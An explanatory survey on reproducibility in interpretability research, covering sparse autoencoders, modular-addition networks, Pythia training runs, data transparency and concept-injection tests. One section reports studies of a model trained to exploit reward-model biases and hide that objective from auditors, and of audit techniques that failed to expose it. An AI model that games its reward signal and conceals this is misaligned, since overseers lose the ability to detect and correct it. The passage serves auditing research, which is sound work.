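An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *a*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

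a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions weak positive ones too. Each feature's column in W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The simplest penalty, L1, is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Instead of a penalty, TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

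A description of an SAE therefore has to cover several choices:

- The training text supplies the activations. A feature for a concept that rarely occurs in the text barely reduces the average error, so training may not produce one.
- The layer fixes which stage of the model's processing the features describe. Each layer usually has its own SAE, and nothing in the objective links the features of one layer to those of the next.
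- The dictionary size is the number of features available.
- The penalty λ, or the limit *k*, controls how many features are active at once.
- The seed sets the starting weights and sometimes more. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it also determined the sample of training text.
- The prompt given to the model that names the features has no effect on the features themselves, but most readers know a feature only by its name.

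The L1 penalty can change which features a dictionary learns, even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with a feature for each represents a blue square by activating both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature that points midway between them can represent it alone at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Leask and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a large dictionary might contain nine combinations of three colours and three shapes instead of six features for the individual colours and shapes.

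In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a more general result for concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as the months of the year, which form a ring in some models' activations. Under idealised assumptions, adding directions lowers the L1-penalised loss even if the existing ones can already reconstruct every point. The proof does not cover TopK, so the sparsity rule may affect how finely an SAE divides a concept.

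### Different seeds

Features have no natural order, so researchers compare two dictionaries by the directions of their features. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Many studies count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

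Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one and found that only 42% had a counterpart that matched in both the encoder and the decoder. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

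Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one dictionary. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

Earlier studies had reported much closer agreement between dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports, based on two seeds, that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, while their main experiments used TopK.

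Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed that the sparsity rule matters. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained each feature. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. They also compared several kinds of SAE on the same layer:

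| Sparsity rule | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionaries at first, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion training tokens.

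The 75% here and the 42% for Pythia are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched decoder directions only and used a different model, a smaller dictionary and another part of the network. A paper that reports overlap between seeds needs to give its matching rule as well as its SAE settings.

The unstable features mattered less to the model's output. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for this difference in frequency. Removing the stable ones still worsened both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

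A feature can also fail to reappear although the new dictionary contains the same information. Suppose one SAE has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features that point along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Each set consists of perpendicular vectors of length 1 and can describe every point in the space. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so their overlap would be zero at the usual threshold of 0.7.

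Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of each dictionary were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were much the same from seed to seed. In an artificial test, they generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team does not claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause. Where one does, a claim about the space that a group of features spans can be reproducible even though claims about the individual features are not.

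### Different training text

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes an experiment on how training text affects SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. The researchers trained one SAE on general web text and another on chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, with the same settings and chat formatting.

They then tried to reconstruct a direction that earlier work had linked to refusals, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. It took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to do this better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

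The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination, so they could not measure how much the seed contributed. The seed alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 32 to 1, though other models might show a smaller difference. A team that had only the web-text dictionary might have concluded that the model has no simple representation of refusal. Researchers who already know which concept they want can train a probe instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found that probes outperformed SAE features at detecting whether a question is answerable.

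The amount of text matters too, in a way that standard scores can hide. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference was:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK (applies the TopK limit across a batch) | L1 penalty |
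|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions were already nearly as good as the reference's, so a reader could not have told from the reconstruction score alone that most of the features were different. The overlap might have been even lower with different seeds, because the runs seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position number in both dictionaries, which is unlikely to be a coincidence when there are thousands of positions.

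The method of choosing activations also affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far apart from one another. The second method favoured unusually large activations. It gave worse reconstructions, but in 79% of comparisons it produced features that were easier to describe. A paper that reports only that it trained on 50 million tokens therefore omits a choice that affects how interpretable the features look.

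### Different dictionary sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with between 768 and 98,304 features. In the second-smallest, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest. An earlier version of the work, Bussmann and Leask's forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), gives this share as 35% in its summary, although its counts for the same two SAEs also come to 43%.

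To check whether the unmatched features held new information, the researchers added features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time. Of the 657 unmatched features, 628 improved the reconstruction. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has no similar feature. Of the 879 matched features, 598 made the reconstruction worse, because they added information the smaller dictionary had already included. Dictionaries of equal size matched on 94% of features, so ordinary variation between training runs can explain only a small part of the 43% left unmatched here.

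The share of features that count as missing depends on the similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2, after looking at where added features stopped improving the reconstruction. At 0.7, more Gemma 2 features would have counted as missing.

Larger dictionaries also contain combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to test whether those directions were sums of a few parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdowns are approximate, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

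Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of basic features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. Researchers who do this also need to report which sizes they tried. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a striking feature appeared in every dictionary or only in the one the paper describes.

### Anthropic's results, repeated on Llama

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), an Anthropic team trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. The team reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise, and changed the model's answers by strengthening individual features. Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

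Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used feature labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini and SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection with one 32,768-feature SAE for each of the model's 32 layers.

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic findings. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation also rose steadily across four groups of sentences, the first unrelated to coffee and the last directly about it. When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they reversed it, the model stopped mentioning coffee in a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract features, for sadness and for making lists, also worked as their labels suggested.

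Steering was sensitive to several settings:

- **Layer.** It worked best in the middle of the model. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.
- **Strength.** A tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only at strength 2 to tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to break down.
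- **Context.** A feature with the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" alone. It responded to words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison".

Ronge and colleagues list all their sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.5 and a seed of 16, so others can reproduce their examples. But they give only one continuation per setting, which doesn't show how much the output would vary between samples at the same setting. The switch from baseball to soccer, for instance, might have been chance.

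They also describe the steering strength in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, they multiplied the feature's current output by the coefficient and added the result to that output. According to the appendix, they multiplied the feature's direction by the coefficient. If a feature has a strength of 3 and the coefficient is 2, the first calculation gives 3 + (2 × 3) = 9 and the second gives 3 + 2 = 5. If the feature is inactive, the first leaves it at 0 and the second raises it to 2. The appendix is probably right, because steering the list feature changed the answer to a prompt about photosynthesis, where that feature was presumably inactive. Anthropic's team instead set each feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation, so a strength of 5 does not mean the same thing in the two studies.

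To apply their results to Claude, Ronge and colleagues have to assume that different models learn similar features when their tasks, data and architectures are similar. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this assumption in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They used a simple map to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes, and found that small and large models represent text in highly similar ways.

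However, the dictionaries have to be similar as well as the models. Paulo and Belrose found large differences between dictionaries for the same model, and Anthropic's largest dictionary had about a thousand times as many features as each one in Llama Scope. The smaller dictionaries might therefore have caused some of the problems with Llama. The successes show that the method works on a second model, but neither they nor the failures can confirm or refute what Anthropic reported about a particular feature in Claude.

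Ronge and colleagues chose individual examples and did not estimate how often steering fails. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for uses where safety depends on the method. This is a fair objection to relying on untested features, but it does not establish that most features are unreliable.

### How features get their labels

Many of the failures on Llama concerned the labels. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead. Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, had the same label but behaved differently. Another feature, with a label about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

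Labels also failed to separate similar features. Layer 18 has five features with "coffee" in their labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each one. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model labels them. Researchers usually collect texts on which a feature is active and ask the model for a short description. A judge model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on other texts, and the share of correct predictions is the label's score. Both the description and the score depend only on what activates the feature, so even a high score does not show what steering with the feature will do.

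The score depends heavily on the test texts. Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts on which the feature was active and 100 on which it was not, so a judge that always answered "active" would score 50%, and a score of 80% would be good. Gerasimov and colleagues used 14 texts for each feature: two with very high activation, ten sampled with a preference for high activation, and two chosen at random. If the feature was active on all of the first 12, a judge that always answered "active" would score at least 86%, so a score of 80% would be worse than always giving that answer.

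Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that random test texts cause the opposite problem. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but its label mentions only Socrates. If the feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, there is about an 88% chance that none of ten random 128-token passages will activate it. In that case, the judge could score perfectly by always answering "inactive", and nobody would discover that the label is incomplete.

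An average score that gives every feature in a dictionary equal weight can also be misleading, because some features are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features responsible for most of the activation were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, which such an average would understate.

To check a label, an outsider needs the texts behind it, the naming prompt, the names of both models, the mix of test texts and the score for that feature. The team that trained the SAE may not have this information if somebody else added the labels later. Switching to a new naming model can also change every label in a public dictionary while the features stay the same, so a paper should identify a feature by its layer and number as well as its label.

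### Released dictionaries

Downloading a published SAE fully solves the seed problem for reproduction, and most researchers do not need to train their own. Anyone who downloads Llama Scope gets the same feature 9463 in layer 18, whatever seed its developers used, because the file already contains the effects of the seed, the training text and every other setting.

When teams share one trained dictionary, their results don't show whether a finding would survive a new training run. Suppose a concept has its own feature in 75% of training runs. A team with one dictionary has a one-in-four chance of finding no such feature, and every other team that uses the same file will get the same result. Ten papers that agree would then amount to one observation. Conclusions that a model lacks a feature are especially vulnerable, because the feature may be absent only from that file.

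Shared SAE files can also create false agreement between features if the SAEs started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team, in personal communication, that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which readers could not have learned from the published descriptions. They think the successful matches probably depended on the shared seed.

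### Making dictionaries more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several ways to make the features depend less on the seed. Changing the sparsity rule helped, as did changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, but both changes usually made the reconstruction worse.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined dictionaries trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. They then trained the new dictionary briefly, on about two million tokens. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while its scores on two tests of removing specific concepts fell slightly. Some features became less stable again during this last round of training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions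 help with reconstruction.

Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE learns groups of directions, so one group can represent a whole ring of months that an ordinary SAE would split among many features. In Mistral-7B, they found 77 ordinary features that responded to the names of months, but only 8 groups. In comparisons on GPT-2, the groups reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary features did. If unstable features often come from different ways of dividing the same space, as Gerasimov and colleagues suggest, groups might agree better between seeds.

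Pooling is the more direct remedy, but it requires several training runs and addresses only variation caused by the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained all their source dictionaries on the same text in the same order, so a concept that was rare in that text could be missing from all of them.

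## The model's own training data and training run: what cannot be checked without them

A language model, like an SAE, comes out of one training run on one body of text. The published parameters are enough for repeating a measurement, but they leave three other questions open:

- Would the same mechanism appear if the developer trained the model again?
- What in the training data produced it?
- Did the training data include the prompts that researchers later used as tests?

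### Clock and pizza

Retraining a very small network takes little compute, so researchers have mostly used toy tasks to study whether a finding recurs from one training run to the next. A common task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, each step is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Zhong and colleagues described two ways to compute the sum from these angles.

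The "clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in a similar network, adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, which attention can do.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The number 10 has coordinates (0.50, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the angle for 1, which is the answer. This method needs only absolute values, which ordinary feed-forward layers compute easily.

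The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 0. Networks make up for this by using several circles that place the numbers in different orders.

The two algorithms also give different scores to a candidate answer *c*. With *w* as the angle of one step, the scores are

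clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 10 + 3, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1.00 and the neighbouring answer, 2, a score of 0.87. The pizza formula gives them 0.26 and 0.22. A pizza network should therefore favour the right answer by a smaller margin when the inputs are far apart on the circle, while a clock network's margin should not shrink. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network whose attention was fixed to treat both inputs alike. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer hardly depended on the distance between the inputs.

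They then trained networks between these two extremes by mixing the attention patterns:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the network's own attention pattern, and J is a matrix of ones, which treats every position alike. At low values of α the networks behaved like the pizza, and at high values like the clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a higher α to behave like the clock. All of these networks learned the same task and reached 100% accuracy on the validation data. Someone with the weights of one network could work out how it adds, but not that a different attention setting would have produced a different method.

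The two algorithms covered only a minority of the networks. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless lists this study among those that make the circle a "robust empirical regularity". Both descriptions may be fair, because the criterion was strict, but a reader who saw only the filtered plots would overestimate how common circles were.

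### One scheme or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza both follow one scheme, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, rather than being separate mechanisms. The theorem breaks a large remainder problem into small ones. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

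A prime number such as 59 cannot be split in this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. Each group of neurons uses one circle to narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on it. Combining a few groups that use different circles leaves a single answer. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks fitted that prediction well. Under this account, the networks can still implement the same method in different ways.

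In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also argue that the details are nearly the same. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks and looked at all the first-layer neurons that share a circle. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc associated with the pizza network.

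Their explanation starts from a simple formula for what each of these neurons receives:

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

Here θ_a and θ_b are the positions of the inputs on the circle, and φ_L and φ_R are shifts that the neuron learns. Together, the neurons form a disc if the shifts are equal and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if they are independent, so neither case gives the clock's circle.

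Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. On their measure of distance, the clock and pizza architectures were 0.02 apart, while a plain network that adds the two input vectors was about 0.10 from one and 0.12 from the other. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The paper gives 703 as the total number of networks in one place and as the number for each architecture in another, so it is unclear how many they trained.

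The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured remains after the reanalysis. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the network's output score depends strongly on the distance between the inputs, the pizza network had 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The dispute is over whether this difference in outputs means that the networks use different algorithms. Architecture also still matters in the newer account, because networks that received the two input vectors side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus in the first layer.

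Even this limited conclusion required both the published weights and new training runs. A second team used the weights to re-examine the two original networks, and the new runs showed that those two were typical.

### Repeated runs of language models

Few groups can afford dozens of language model training runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs to the existing one for each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. They published about 7,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. All the runs used the same code, settings and collection of text, but each run at a given size had a different random seed. The seed changed both the starting parameters and how the text was shuffled and packed into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

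In these runs, Trott followed the heads that attend to the preceding token. He scored each head by the average share of attention it gives that token across positions. In all four model sizes he examined, the strongest head's score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

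The heads' location was less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

The agreement in timing is a little less impressive than it looks from the figures. Trott looked at only a few checkpoints after step 1,000, and any two curves that rise once and then stay high will be strongly correlated. He also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so heads with the same score might still have different functions.

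Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard tests and the linguistic information that probes could read from the models' activations developed along much the same course in almost every training run. Individual answers agreed less, with Cohen's kappa between runs settling at about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions. If a test has four options and models choose each equally often, two runs with that kappa give the same answer on about 63% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. Two runs with the same average score can therefore get different questions right, which causes the same difficulty for circuit studies as a change of prompt template.

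Two of the ten runs at the study's largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers in accuracy. Only these two had sudden spikes in training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. A researcher with only the final weights of one of them could not have compared it with the other runs or seen the spike. The study did not include larger models, so it is not clear how often they go wrong in this way.

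### What open training data adds

Pythia's training text is public, and van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled version for each seed, so a researcher can list the text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. If a head forms between steps 512 and 1,000, the text that could have contributed to it is the roughly one billion tokens in those 488 steps, plus everything before them.

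Trott's results help narrow down the cause. The seeds shuffled the text differently, so the runs had trained on different passages when their heads formed at around two billion tokens. A pattern common to almost any sample of the text, such as the preceding word usually helping to predict the next one, is therefore a more plausible cause than any single document.

Open data also lets researchers choose prompts based on what was in the model's training text. The study of copying circuits in Pythia, for example, sorted words by their frequency in that text. If the text were unpublished, researchers would have to estimate the frequencies from another collection, and a failure to find a separate mechanism for rare words might only mean that the estimates were poor.

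Counts and timing can suggest a cause but cannot establish it. The direct test is to remove or change the suspected text, train again and see whether the mechanism still forms. Repeating this with several seeds would separate the effect of the text from ordinary variation between runs. The test requires the data, the training code and enough computing power, so it is practical mainly for small models. OLMo is another model family with public training data, and researchers have used its checkpoints for introspection tests.

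Checking whether the training data contains the test prompts is easier, because it takes only a search of the text. Such overlap can affect interpretability results as well as benchmark scores. The sentence in which John and Mary go to the store has appeared in many papers on the GPT-2 circuit, so a recent model may have been trained on it together with the answer. A circuit found with that sentence might recall the answer instead of working out who receives the object. The original GPT-2 study does not have this problem, because the model is older than the paper. For newer models with unpublished training data, new names and templates reduce the risk of recall, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

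### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish, assessing their main models as of May 2025. Five of the 100 items concern the properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether it is described well enough for somebody to rebuild it. The companies averaged 15% on these items, and eight scored zero. They averaged 31% on 12 items about how they acquired their data.

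Publishing the weights did not guarantee much openness about the data:

| Open-weight model | How the data was acquired | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Meta Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |

For Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the 20% represents one item, the size of the data. Many of the interpretability results described so far come from earlier or related models in the Llama and Qwen families. Outsiders can measure those models freely but have little information about where a mechanism came from.

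None of the 13 companies, not even IBM, which earned every point for training data, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities. If developers do not report the overlap for their own published benchmarks, an outside researcher is unlikely to learn whether a set of interpretability prompts was in the training data.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. According to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), the team changed the items and made several stricter. The set of companies also changed, and six of the 13 did not submit a report, so the team collected their information itself. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power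 used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index excludes non-profit and academic developers, so it understates what is available to researchers who can choose their model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, but point out that scores vary too widely for such pressures to explain everything.

### Models trained to have a hidden trait

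In some interpretability studies, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden trait and then test whether their tools can find it. The fine-tuning data is therefore part of the experimental method, just as the prompts are. Without that data, readers cannot tell what the tools were supposed to find or how well the training hid the trait.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to uncover this objective. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and published the model and its data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

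The researchers first trained the model on the same artificial documents as the original. These describe 52 supposed biases of reward models (a later passage counts 51), such as favouring responses that recommend films, use needless decimal places or encourage people to vote. The researchers then generated several answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts and trained the model to prefer the ones that exploited the most biases. Finally, they trained it to resist questions designed to make it reveal its objective.

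The finished model also generalised to exploit five biases that the researchers had left out of the second stage. A model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, without seeing worse ones for comparison, generalised less well. The trait therefore depends on the training method as well as the documents, so a paper has to describe both.

Two audit techniques that had worked on the original model failed on the new one. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, and in the other, the model completes a third-person description of "the assistant". The original study reported that these revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each 100 times on the finished model and found rates near zero.

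The user-message result could easily be bad luck, since a technique that succeeds 1.2% of the time has a 30% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. If the third-person technique still had a success rate of 11.4%, the chance of no successes would be less than one in 100,000, so it almost certainly works less well on the new model.

The cause is harder to identify because several things changed at once. The new model has a different base, and preference training replaced the original's combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. Its concealment training may also have been more thorough. Sheshadri and colleagues also left out a tag that the original study had placed before each document to stop the model from revealing its goal when given an empty prompt. Because the data and the model are public, other researchers can change these one at a time.

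The public data also let Sheshadri and colleagues look for a link between a feature and the training documents. They ranked the features of an existing SAE for the base Llama model by total activity at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One of them, feature 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a decimal place. It was also active where the training documents described the biases. In the base model, it responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and to some text about machine learning.

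This suggests that fine-tuning attached the new behaviour to an existing feature. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers chose the feature by inspection. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and check whether the model stops exploiting the biases. The researchers did not run their own auditing contest, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

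A small follow-up forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, used the same release to compare the fine-tuned model with its base. Some features associated with concealment came from the fine-tuning, while others were existing language patterns that it had strengthened. Without the base model, researchers could have mistaken the existing patterns for products of the deceptive training. The signal appeared only in activations from the assistant's responses and disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations.

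A tool may succeed on a single trained model because of some accident of that model's training. Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and repeated the set on Qwen3-32B. Each behaviour appears in four models on average, so researchers can check whether a tool finds the behaviour itself or only one version of it. Training this many models is feasible because fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. The pretraining data of Llama and Qwen remains secret, so nobody outside the companies can trace what the models had learned about reward models or deception before fine-tuning.

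## Closed models: the attempts to replicate concept injection

Anthropic's Claude models are closed, unlike Llama and Qwen. Outsiders can send Claude text and read its replies, but they cannot record or change its activations. Concept injection, a test of whether a model notices steering, requires doing both. Several groups have therefore used open-weight models to try to replicate a well-known concept injection result for Claude.

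### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, investigated whether language models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey added a known concept to Claude's activations and checked whether the model reported it. Conversation alone cannot settle the question, because models learn from human writing how people describe their thoughts and can produce similar descriptions whether or not they are accurate.

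To make a vector for "dust", he gave the model the request "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words and subtracted their average:

v = a_dust − average(a_baseline)

In the test prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. The prompt ended with the question "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" From just before this question until the end of the reply, he added the vector to the activations *h* at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

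h′ = h + αv

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply met four criteria:

- It said that there was an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the injection before mentioning the concept.
- It was coherent.

The rule about order excludes replies in which the model could have worked out the answer from its own words. In one such reply, the model first denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and then changed its answer to yes.

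Lindsey's definition of introspection is stricter than these marking rules. The model's report must be accurate, must depend causally on the state it describes, must not come from the model reading its own output, and must derive from an internal representation of that state. He acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and the other Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. The 20% is a best case, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength based on their results. This probably did not inflate the rate much, since a reworded prompt gave 18% in 50 trials with Opus 4.1. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. The model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were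 as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength.

### What Anthropic published

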